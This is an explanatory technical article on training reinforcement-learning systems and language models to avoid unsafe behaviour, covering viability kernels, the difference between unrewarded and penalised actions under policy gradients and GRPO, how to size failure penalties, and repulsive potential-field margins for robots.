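# Training AI systems to keep away from unsafe behaviour: what penalties, constraints, shields, safe exploration and refusal training achieve

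## What separates avoiding unsafe behaviour from not rewarding it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula scores what happened, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers train walking robots and car controllers this way, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training chatbots. Most of these systems can do things their designers want to rule out, such as hitting a pedestrian or giving working instructions for making a poison.

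A designer can leave unsafe behaviour unrewarded and let behaviour that earns more reward replace it. Or the designer can try to produce a system that keeps avoiding unsafe behaviour when the road is icy, when a request is oddly worded, or after somebody else has trained it further. With the most common training algorithms, though, withholding a reward differs less from imposing a penalty than it might seem.

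### Basic terms

A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action, now usually a neural network that gives every available action a probability. The reward is the number the system receives after each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a whole run. Most designers shrink later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A value function gives the expected return from a given state onwards.

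Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, typically a language model trained on a large body of text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain how the terms apply to fine-tuning in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete.

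### The point of no return

The unsafe set contains the states or outputs that the designer has declared must not occur, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. A collision can become unavoidable before the car touches anyone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) describe two cars approaching a person in the road. One is so close and so fast that it will hit the person even if it brakes at once, while the other still has room to slow down.

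Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. It cannot steer around the pedestrian, and braking can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so even under full braking it will hit the pedestrian after about 1.4 seconds. Thomas, Luo and Ma call such a state irrecoverable because it lies outside the unsafe set, but every possible sequence of actions leads into that set. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if failure is certain within k steps whatever the controller does. At ten decisions a second, this car's state is 14-irrecoverable.

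The states that are neither unsafe nor irrecoverable form the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. The car is inside the kernel as long as its gap to the pedestrian exceeds its stopping distance, which grows with speed, from about 6 metres at 10 metres per second to 25 at 20 and 56 at 30. The smallest example in the literature is probably the spaceship in *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), which has five possible states. In state 5 it has crashed, and in state 4 it has not yet crashed but cannot avoid it, so the kernel consists of states 1 to 3.

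Any safeguard has to take effect at the edge of the kernel or earlier. A rule that forbids only actions whose very next result is a collision takes effect too late. The car that can no longer avoid a crash can obey this rule for more than a second before it runs out of permitted actions. Massiani, Heim and colleagues raise this objection to constraining a controller one step at a time.

The designer can usually write down the unsafe set but not the kernel, because the kernel depends on how the world responds, for example on a car's brakes and tyres and on the road. Thomas, Luo and Ma therefore ask the designer for only the unsafe set. They also assume that once a state is irrecoverable, failure follows within a bounded number of steps. A system that predicts at least that many steps ahead can then find the edge of the kernel itself. For a car, it is enough to predict as far ahead as the time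 the car takes to stop.

The definition is more complicated when outcomes depend on chance. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a state in the kernel only if some policy starting there has zero probability of ever failing. By this strict standard, a car heading towards a pedestrian is already outside the kernel if its brakes fail once in a million stops. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a state is viable if some policy stays safe with high probability over a fixed number of steps.

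A model that only writes text can stop at any word, so almost no half-written answer is strictly irrecoverable. Its safety depends instead on how likely the trained model is to stop once it has begun an unsafe answer. An AI agent that can delete files or send payments can, like the car, reach states from which it cannot recover.

### No reward and a penalty, compared

Most current methods for training language models, and many for robots, belong to the policy-gradient family. The network assigns each action a score called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so that a higher logit means a more probable action. Training then moves the logits in whatever direction raises the expected reward. For a single decision, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the size of the move, up to a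 learning rate:

push on an action's logit = probability of the action × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is taken over the policy's own choices, so whenever it is above zero, training makes an action with zero reward less likely, even without a penalty.

Adding the same constant to every reward raises an action's reward and the average reward by the same amount, so the policy update stays the same. Textbooks describe this as the freedom to choose a baseline. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that for REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of the family, the baseline adds a term whose expected value is zero. The sign of a reward therefore has no effect by itself. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and −10 train the same policy as rewards of 11, 10.5 and 0, so a designer who never uses negative rewards may be training the same policy as one who uses a penalty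 of ten.

The push depends on the gap between rewards. In an example with three actions, two are safe, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and one is unsafe, with a reward of either 0 or −10. The table shows the pushes both when all three actions are equally likely and late in training, when the best action has nearly all the probability and the unsafe one has 0.001.

| Stage of training | Unsafe reward | Push on best safe action | Push on second safe action | Push on unsafe action |
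|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0 | +0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Equal probabilities | −10 | +1.28 | +1.11 | −2.39 |
| Unsafe action at 0.001 | 0 | +0.001 | about 0 | −0.001 |
| Unsafe action at 0.001 | −10 | +0.011 | about 0 | −0.011 |

The penalty and the missing reward push in the same direction and have the same form, but at the start the penalty pushes about 14 times as hard. Both pushes nearly vanish late in training, when the policy has almost stopped producing the behaviour, because the formula multiplies everything by the probability of the action. With that probability at 0.001, the push against the penalised action is weaker than the push against the merely unrewarded one was at the start.

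### How fast the force fades

With only two actions, one safe and one unsafe, the formula gives the whole course of training. Suppose the two actions start out equally likely, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradients are exact. If the safe action earns a reward of 1 and the unsafe action 0, reducing the unsafe action's probability to 0.001 takes about 5,000 updates. The next halving takes another 5,000, and the one after that 10,000. With an unsafe reward of −10, each of these figures is about eleven times smaller, but every halving still takes twice as many updates as the last. Mei and colleagues prove more generally that, under this method, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates and can shrink no faster.

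In tasks with many steps, the formula has another factor, which is how often the policy visits the state. A policy that has learned to stay away from a cliff gets almost no further training on what to do at the edge, and its network can forget the danger as it keeps learning other things.

In language models the problem is worse, because training works from samples. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the algorithm directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the model writes one during training. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and the algorithm draws eight answers per prompt, more than 99% of these sets of eight contain no harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues showed the effect on a very small model, DistilGPT2, which completed a single prompt with at most two tokens, so that they could compute the exact probability of an offensive completion. Two standard algorithms cut this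 probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. They then trained a second model to generate low-scoring answers and lowered the first model's probability of giving those answers. With this method, offensive completions kept getting rarer throughout training and ended up far rarer than with the standard algorithms, at nearly the same average reward. On two larger but still small models (135 million and 1 billion parameters), the method also gave a better trade-off between average score and very bad answers, though it requires sampling from two models instead of one.

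*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected update for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's answers to it earn almost the same reward. This includes prompts that the model nearly always refuses. Optimisers that rescale the update as a whole do not help much, because these prompts still contribute very little to it compared with other prompts.

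In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematical problems by penalising only wrong answers. The updates stopped once the errors stopped, which they count as an advantage, and the models kept the rest of their knowledge. In safety training, the same effect means that the pressure stops once unsafe behaviour becomes rare, which may still be far too often for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

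Many algorithms also reward the policy for keeping its choices spread out, or penalize it for drifting away from the original model, and this changes where training ends up. If the bonus for spread has a weight of 1, the probability of the unsafe action in the two-action example settles at 27% when its reward is 0, and at less than 0.002% when its reward is −10. The size of the penalty then determines how rare the behaviour finally becomes, as well as how quickly it gets there.

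### Where the equivalence breaks down

The baseline argument assumes that every run lasts equally long. Many robot simulators break this assumption by ending the run when the robot falls and giving a constant "alive bonus" for each step until then. The bonus acts as a penalty on falling, because a robot that falls loses all the bonus it could still have earned. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step can add up to 100 in total. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their walking tasks because it implicitly contained the safety objective.

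The argument also depends on the samples coming from the policy being trained. Engineers often reuse samples from an older version or another model, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the baseline then no longer cancels out. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a variant that deliberately shifts the baseline, which strengthens the pull of high-reward samples but weakens the push against low-reward ones that safety training relies on.

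Even with fresh samples, the argument holds only for the average update. Without a baseline, a zero-reward sample contributes nothing to the update, and its probability falls only because others rise. With a positive baseline, the same sample gets a negative weight, which made learning markedly steadier in some of the experiments in *Zero Collapse* (2026). *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that adding a constant to the reward also changed how well agents learned in a widely used implementation where two parts of the update share one limit on their size. After the two parts were separated and some settings retuned, the sign of the reward was no longer the main factor.

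Language models allow a direct test when each answer is either right or wrong. A trainer can reward the right answers and ignore the wrong ones, or penalise the wrong answers and ignore the right ones. The two schemes differ by a constant, so they should teach the same thing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared them on science questions, with training sets of 8 and of 1,024 examples, and found comparable first-try accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found similar first-try accuracy on mathematics, with 74.1% for rewards only and 75.7% for penalties only, up from 63.2% before training. However, their models differed in the variety of their answers. Given 256 tries per problem, the penalty-only model solved 96.9% of problems, as many as before training, and the reward-only model solved 91.2%.

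Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at individual updates. A reward concentrates probability on the answer the model happened to write. A penalty moves probability from that answer to the alternatives, in proportion to how likely they already were. This can also work against safety, because the likeliest alternative to a harmful answer may be another wording of it. That wording then becomes more likely until training samples and penalises it too.

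The largest departure comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm for language models. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division removes the scale of the rewards, so making a penalty larger has much less effect. If the three actions from the table form one group with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the unsafe answer gets a weight of −1.22. Changing its reward from 0 to −10 changes the weight to −1.41, which is about 15% stronger, whereas under the plain formula it became 14 times stronger. The same change shrinks the difference between the two safe answers' weights from 1.22 to 0.10, so the model learns much less about which of them is better.

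*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general. As the penalty on one answer grows without limit, the size of its weight approaches a ceiling of √(G − 1), where G is the number of answers in the group, and the differences among the other answers' weights shrink to zero. *ViRA* (2026) shows what happens when the penalty is very small. If all twelve answers in a group are correct and one carries an extra penalty, however tiny, that answer gets a weight of −3.32, whereas a wrong answer in a half-correct group gets only −1. A trainer who raises the penalty for unsafe answers tenfold under GRPO should therefore not expect close to a tenfold effect.

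### What would count as repulsion

If the sign of the reward does not distinguish avoidance from indifference, and its size does so only partly, telling them apart requires looking for three things in the trained system's behaviour.

One difference is that avoiding unsafe behaviour can include keeping a distance from the boundary, which penalties alone do not ensure. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, shows that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the best policy for the penalised task is also the best among all safe policies for the original task. Under the theory's idealised assumptions, this policy never fails, but it goes as close as the task rewards to the edge of the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can still be avoided. Increasing the penalty further does not change this.

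A later study by an overlapping team trained policies to keep their distance from danger. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) combined a penalty for failure with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A safe policy has fewer actions to choose from near a danger, so it earns less of the bonus there and learns to prefer states with more safe actions. One test rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees and penalised it for passing 90. The larger the weight on entropy, the closer to upright the pendulum settled. When its movements were disturbed by random noise that was absent from training, the policies trained with more entropy withstood stronger noise. A hopping robot gave the same result.

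Keeping that distance made the robot hop more slowly, and at high settings some training runs produced a robot that just stood still. A large entropy bonus can also outweigh a fixed penalty and make the policy less safe, so the penalty has to grow with the bonus. The evidence linking entropy to noise resistance comes from these experiments, and the team left a formal proof to later work.

A system that is repelled by unsafe states should also move back to safety after a disturbance. If a gust pushes a drone towards a wall, the drone should move away again. Control engineers can build this in with a barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside a chosen safe region and must increase whenever the system is outside it. This works only if the chosen region is smaller than the viability kernel, which leaves a margin between their edges where the system can still recover. Outside the kernel,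 it cannot.

The most demanding sign of avoidance is that it persists after training ends or continues on something else without the penalty. In the two-action example, 5,000 updates brought the probability of the unsafe action down to 0.001. If someone then fine-tunes the policy on examples of that action, about 40 updates at the same learning rate restore even odds. Fine-tuning works this quickly because it does not wait for the policy to produce the action, so the action's low probability does not shrink the updates as it did before. Had the unsafe reward been −10 for the same 5,000 updates, restoring even odds would take about 52 updates, only a dozen more for a training signal eleven times as strong. Real networks share their weights among many behaviours and the numbers will differ, but it would be unwise to assume that a harsh penalty leaves a lasting aversion.

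### Kinds of margin and families of methods

A margin is how much must change before the system behaves unsafely. It is active if training creates and maintains it, so that the system turns away before it reaches the unsafe set. The change can be in position, reward or the network's weights, so a margin means little without its unit.

| Margin | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance margin | How far from the unsafe set the policy stays | Steps, metres, degrees |
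| Value margin | Gap in expected return between the best safe action and the best unsafe one | Units of reward |
| Slack | Unused part of a limit on unsafe behaviour | The unit of the limit, such as failures per run |
| Refusal depth | How far into a reply safety training still changes what the model would say | Words or tokens |
| Weight margin | How far the model's parameters can move before safe behaviour fails | Distance between parameter settings |

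A value margin and a distance margin cannot be converted into one another. A policy can have a very large value margin and no distance margin, as the penalised policies in *Safe Value Functions* do. A value margin also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten makes it ten times larger without changing the best policy.

Five families of methods try to create such margins:

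- Penalties subtract reward when the system enters an unsafe state, or already when it comes near one.
- Constrained training sets a limit on unsafe behaviour and adjusts the pressure on the policy until it meets the limit.
- Shields, also called safety filters, stand outside the policy and block or replace actions that they judge unsafe.
- Safe exploration keeps the system out of the unsafe set while it is still learning.
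- Refusal training fine-tunes a language model to decline harmful requests, which often changes little beyond the first few words of the reply, and newer variants also push down harmful answers or the internal states that lead to them.

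## Setting the size of a penalty for unsafe states

A penalty for failure works if a system can never get a higher return by failing than by staying safe. The designer has to compare the most reward the system could collect on the way to an unsafe state with the amount the penalty subtracts. A delayed penalty has less effect because the discount factor reduces its weight. A penalty also has less effect when failure is unlikely, so if an action leads to failure one time in a hundred, a penalty of 100 lowers its expected return by only 1.

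### Why a finite penalty is enough

Any penalty above a finite threshold makes every optimal controller safe, as Massiani and colleagues prove for systems without chance that fail within some maximum time T once they have left the viability kernel. The designer charges the penalty once, at the moment of failure. In continuous time it is large enough if it exceeds

p* = (R × τ − V) × e^(T/τ) − R × τ

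R is the highest reward per unit of time outside the kernel, and V is the lowest return that the best safe controller gets from any state inside it. The time τ measures how far ahead the system looks. A reward that arrives after a time τ counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The bracket is an upper limit on how much more the system could gain by failing than by staying safe, and the exponential makes up for the delay before the penalty arrives.

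Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf, which breaks if it falls to the ground. A badly designed reward subtracts 1 per unit of time until the robot reaches the far end of the shelf, and adds 1 per unit of time while it falls. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units, and τ, which sets how far ahead the robot looks, is 1. If the fall lasts 1 unit, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 4.4. It has to exceed 39 for a fall of 3 units, and 295 for a fall of 5. If the designer applied the penalty when the robot left the shelf instead, a penalty of 2 would be enough however long the fall lasted. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earlier event when one event leads to another. Making the robot look further ahead lowers the required penalty only up to a point. With a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 59 at a τ of 0.2 to 4.4 at a τ of 1, but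 rises to 5.4 at a τ of 10, because the robot then counts more of the negative reward for crossing the shelf.

The task reward can raise the threshold just as much. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near that position at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could also collect the reward while speeding towards failure. A third reward function subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, which reduced the reward for safe manoeuvres, and the penalty had to reach 136.

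### A penalty the designer can calculate

Few designers know the value of the worst safe state. The bound that Thomas and colleagues derive needs only the range of rewards per step and a limit H on the number of steps between the point of no return and the failure itself. In their set-up a system that has failed stays in the failed state and receives −C at every later step. An action that makes failure unavoidable can earn at most r_max for H steps and −C for ever after. With a discount factor γ, this adds up to

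(r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H) / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the system can stay safe for ever, so it is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action has the higher value if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The table shows this calculation for rewards between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the equivalent one-time penalty, C / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Steps to failure (H) | C must exceed | Same penalty as a single charge |
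|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

A penalty of 0.11 is small, but the failed system receives it at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, applying C from the formula only once makes the penalty 100 times too small. The last row shows the penalty needed when a short-sighted system faces a slow failure. Penalties of that size cause problems in training, so it is better to raise the discount factor or penalise an earlier event.

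C also depends on the range of the rewards. For rewards between −1 and 0 and an H of 10, C has to exceed 1.11 rather than 0.11. The failed state is then as far below the other rewards as before, and the best policy is the same. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, C has to grow tenfold too. The bound is based on the best conceivable doomed run and the worst conceivable safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

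### The calculated penalty in training

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization. After each run, it retrains a set of neural networks that predict the next state, and recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. It then simulates ten steps ahead from states the robot has already visited and trains the policy mostly on these simulated steps, so the policy can learn from many simulated failures.

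The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, and they failed if they fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The comparison included four safe-learning methods that do not predict future states. One of them, Recovery RL, switches to a separate recovery policy when it estimates that danger is near, and the other three penalise or limit estimated risk. The new algorithm earned at least as much reward as these four methods, with far fewer failures, on average over five training runs.

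Some of that advantage may come from the prediction rather than the penalty. The algorithm the method builds on, which amounts to setting C to zero, is a cleaner comparison. It learned about as quickly but failed more often. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning.

The safety proof does not cover the algorithm tested in the experiments. The proof requires the system to assume the worst next state that its networks predict is possible. The tested algorithm instead averaged over the networks' predictions, because assuming the worst seemed to make the robots too cautious to explore.

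### When a penalty creates distance

Above the threshold, a larger penalty widens the value margin, but the distance margin need not grow with it.

Suppose a walker can follow the edge of a cliff for 10 steps or take a path further inland for 12, and loses 1 point per step. If the walker never slips, it never incurs the penalty for falling. It therefore loses 10 points along the edge and 12 inland, and the edge remains the better route even if the penalty is a million points.

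Now suppose that each step along the edge carries a 1% chance of falling. The chance of falling somewhere on the way is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If all ten steps count even after a fall, the expected total for the edge is 10 plus 0.096 times the penalty, and the detour has the lower total once the penalty exceeds about 21. If a fall ends the run, the remaining steps don't count, and the threshold rises to about 25.5.

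| Chance of falling per step | Chance of falling on the edge path | Penalty above which the detour pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None is large enough |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 201 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 21 |
| 5% | 40% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 3 |

The threshold is the extra reward from the risky route, here 2, divided by the probability of failure it adds. A given penalty therefore keeps the walker away only from dangers that are frequent enough. At a penalty of 100, the walker avoids the edge only if it slips more often than about once in 500 steps. Raising the penalty from 21 to 21,000 does not move the walker any further from the edge, because the inland path is already free of risk. A walker trained in a simulator without slips will follow the edge even on slippery ground.

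Random actions during training can take the place of slips. The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto shows this with two algorithms on a cliff where each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 100. Both algorithms take a random action 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the best known action will follow it. This ignores later random steps, so Q-learning learns the path along the edge and keeps falling off while it explores. SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action that actually follows, including random ones. Falls therefore lower its estimates for states near the edge, and it learns a path further away. With four directions to choose from, one random step in four goes over the edge, a risk of 2.5% per step. On a ten-step edge, a detour that adds two steps therefore lowers the expected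 total penalty once the penalty for a fall exceeds about 9. If SARSA gradually stops exploring, its path moves back to the edge.

Massiani and colleagues produced the same effect on a similar cliff with their entropy bonus, and a larger bonus moved the path further from the edge. Engineers often reduce this bonus late in training, but Massiani and colleagues advise against doing so when the system has to withstand noise.

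A policy trained this way gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. However, it has been proved that a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any level the designer chooses, and that above a finite threshold the most probable action is always safe. The designer can therefore train with randomness and then deploy a version that always takes the most probable action.

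### When the risks are unknown

The cliff calculation requires the failure probability of each route, which a designer seldom knows. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works without knowing these probabilities. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

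They bound this penalty with two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest that a run can be expected to last. The controllability, K, is the smallest difference in failure probability between any two policies that differ in it at all. A riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D, and it adds at least K to the probability of failure. A penalty above

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

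is therefore always enough. This is the division from the cliff example, with the worst case on both sides.

Calculating the Minmax penalty exactly is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), so researchers estimate it from what the system has learned. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which the system tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty. The rule has no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It also adapts to the scale of the rewards, so nobody has to adjust the penalty by hand when the rewards change.

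In a grid with a pool of lava, the system learned either the short path past the lava or the long one around it, depending on how noisy its movements were. In a simulated robot task with obstacles, Nangue Tasse and colleagues obtained safer policies than those produced by the constrained methods they compared against. The robot still reached its goal where it could do so safely, but its returns were lower.

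The estimate has no separate term for K, which could matter when a risky route adds only a little risk. In the cliff example with 1% slips, the step costs alone give a spread of values of about 12, and at a penalty of 12 the edge path still has the higher expected return. Failures early in training reduce the lowest value and so raise the penalty, which may well end up above 21, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

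No penalty size suits a designer who will accept some risk. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a system that can stay where it is for no reward or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The designer's risk limit allows the action 10% of the time. With their discount factor of 0.1, it is best to take the action every time if the penalty is below 10, and never if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good. A designer who wants a particular failure rate above zero has to set it as an explicit limit, as constrained training does.

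### A procedure for choosing the penalty

1. Write down the unsafe states, and make sure the system collects no reward after it has failed. Check whether it can earn reward in states that are already beyond saving, as the satellite could, and remove that reward if possible.
2. Find the smallest and largest reward per step, and estimate the longest time from the point of no return to the failure. For a car, this is at most the time it needs to stop.
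3. Calculate C with the formula of Thomas and colleagues. If the system pays the penalty only once, divide C by 1 − γ.
4. Decide which disturbances the system should keep a distance from, and include them in training. For the rarest of these, divide the reward gained on the risky route by the failure probability it adds, and raise the penalty to that level if it is lower.
5. Train with this penalty and with a few smaller and larger ones. Switch exploration off, measure failures and return, and keep the smallest penalty that gives an acceptable failure rate.

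The theorems support using a large penalty, because raising it above the threshold loses nothing. But they describe optimal policies with exact values, and training a neural network yields neither. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for a network. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

### Signs that the penalty has the wrong size

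*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trained the same algorithm with a low and a high penalty on two tasks. In the first, a simulated vehicle had to follow a line that swung up to 2.5 metres from the middle of the lane, although the safe area ended at 1.8 metres. In the second, a quadrotor drone had to fly a vertical loop that rose half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. Each setting had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

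| Task and penalty | Safe episodes | Typical distance from the target path | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, low | 1.8% | 0.53 m (sideways) | 8.12 m |
| Vehicle, high | 100% | 1.11 m (sideways) | none |
| Drone, low | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone, high | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |

The high penalty was also safer than two standard constrained methods, which kept between 30% and 70% of episodes safe. However, the vehicle's tracking error was twice as large. Safety did not require an error that large, because Yun and colleagues' proposed method, which corrects unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out, was also safe in every episode and had an error of 0.53 metres.

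When a penalty is too small, failures continue at a steady rate while the return keeps rising. A designer can check for this by comparing the returns of failed and safe runs, with the penalty included. If the failed runs score higher, training is reinforcing failure. If they score lower but failures persist, a larger penalty may not help, because some runs may start in states from which no policy can recover, or failures may have become too rare in the training samples to have much effect.

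An overly large penalty can stop a system from learning the task. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for crossing a beam and a penalty of 100 for falling off. At the start of training it falls in 30% of attempts, so its average return per attempt is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23, while standing still returns 0. With practice it might fall in only 2% of attempts, which would raise the average to 7.8, but it never gets that practice if it learns to stand still first. Signs of this problem are a failure rate near zero, a return that stays flat, and a robot that keeps visiting the same few states. One remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the robot improves. Some algorithms adjust the weight of the penalty automatically.

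Large penalties also destabilise the value estimates. A value network typically learns by reducing its squared errors. If it fails to predict a penalty of 1,000, that error counts a million times as much as an error of 1, so a few failures can dominate an update and make it harder to tell which safe actions are better. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make the updates noisier and the policy overly conservative. In practice, the network's error jumps after each failure, and training runs that differ only in their random seed end up with very different policies.

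A penalty can also fail because of its shape. Engineers often make it grow with the square of the violation, because a smooth function is easier to optimise. According to *CSPO*, smooth penalties typically match the original limit exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. Suppose a system gains 1 for every metre it goes past a limit and loses w times the square of the distance. Its total is highest when it goes 1/(2w) metres too far, which is 5 centimetres at a weight of 10 and half a centimetre at 100. If it instead loses w times the distance, any weight above 1 keeps it within the limit. Small violations that shrink as the weight rises but never disappear suggest that the penalty is too weak near the limit, and that a fixed penalty for crossing it, or one proportional to the distance, would work better.

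## Starting the penalty before the unsafe boundary

A penalty for falling keeps a walker away from a cliff edge only if the walker sometimes slips. The designer can also penalise the walker for being near the edge. In the cliff example, the walker loses 2 more points on the inland path than on the 10-step path along the edge. If each step along the edge carries an extra penalty of more than 0.2 points, the walker goes inland even if it never slips.

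Such a warning zone creates a distance margin directly, because the best policy moves away from the boundary until the reward lost to a longer detour would exceed the penalty avoided. The designer has to decide where the zone begins and how large the penalty inside it should be. If nobody can define the zone in advance, the system also has to learn to recognise it.

### Repulsive fields around obstacles

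Roboticists have long steered robots with artificial potential fields, in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, give the standard formula for the repulsive part:

potential = ½ × k × (1/d − 1/d₀)² if d is at most d₀, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, d₀ is the range of the field and k is its strength. With a range of 10 centimetres, the potential is 16 times as high at 2 centimetres as at 5 centimetres, and 81 times as high at 1 centimetre as at 5. A controller that only follows the resulting force can get stuck where attraction to the goal and repulsion from obstacles cancel, and it may fail to reach a goal close to an obstacle.

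Reinforcement learning can use a similar field as a penalty. Training optimizes reward over the whole run, so the policy can learn to move away from the goal for a while to get around an obstacle. A goal inside the field can still be a problem, because the penalty for reaching it may exceed the reward.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested the effect of adding a potential field to a collision penalty. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal without hitting two pillars that it could not sense. The pillars drifted randomly around the same two places in every run, so the policy could learn roughly where they were, but only through the reward. The extra penalty began 80 millimetres from a pillar's surface and rose with the square of the distance past that boundary.

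The trained arm's smallest clearance from the pillars was 9.6 millimetres without the field and 47.9 millimetres with it. With the field, the arm still entered the outer part of the zone, where the penalty is low (16% of its maximum at 47.9 millimetres).

Hao then increased the radius of the pillars from the 30 millimetres used in training to as much as 55. With the field, the arm reached the goal without a collision in more than 88% of runs at every radius, while the figure without it fell below 10% at the largest radius. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The field made the arm's path about 19% longer.

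The margin in this experiment is a fixed buffer. The policy cannot detect that a pillar has grown, so each extra millimetre of radius reduces the clearance by a millimetre. A policy that senses obstacles can adjust. Ikeshima and colleagues gave theirs the measured distance and direction to the nearest obstacle and trained it in simulation with stationary objects. It then avoided moving obstacles on a real arm without further training. Their method worked with or without a potential field in the reward, so good sensing may partly replace the penalty zone. In Hao's task, however, the field also helped policies that could observe the pillars.

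### Why potential-based shaping adds no margin

Potential-based shaping has a similar name but a different effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proposed it as a way to speed up learning. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor:

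γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is −1 near the cliff edge and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.99. The walker loses 0.99 when it enters the zone near the edge, gains 0.01 for each further step inside, and gains 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero however long the walker stays, so the edge path remains the best route.

The same cancellation happens with any potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping changes the return of every policy by the same constant, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping also shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so the value margin stays the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. Shaping can therefore steer a system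 away from danger early in training, but this effect fades as the system learns the true values.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A warning zone is meant to change the best policy. Hao's field penalises the arm for every step it spends near a pillar and never offsets that penalty with a later reward.

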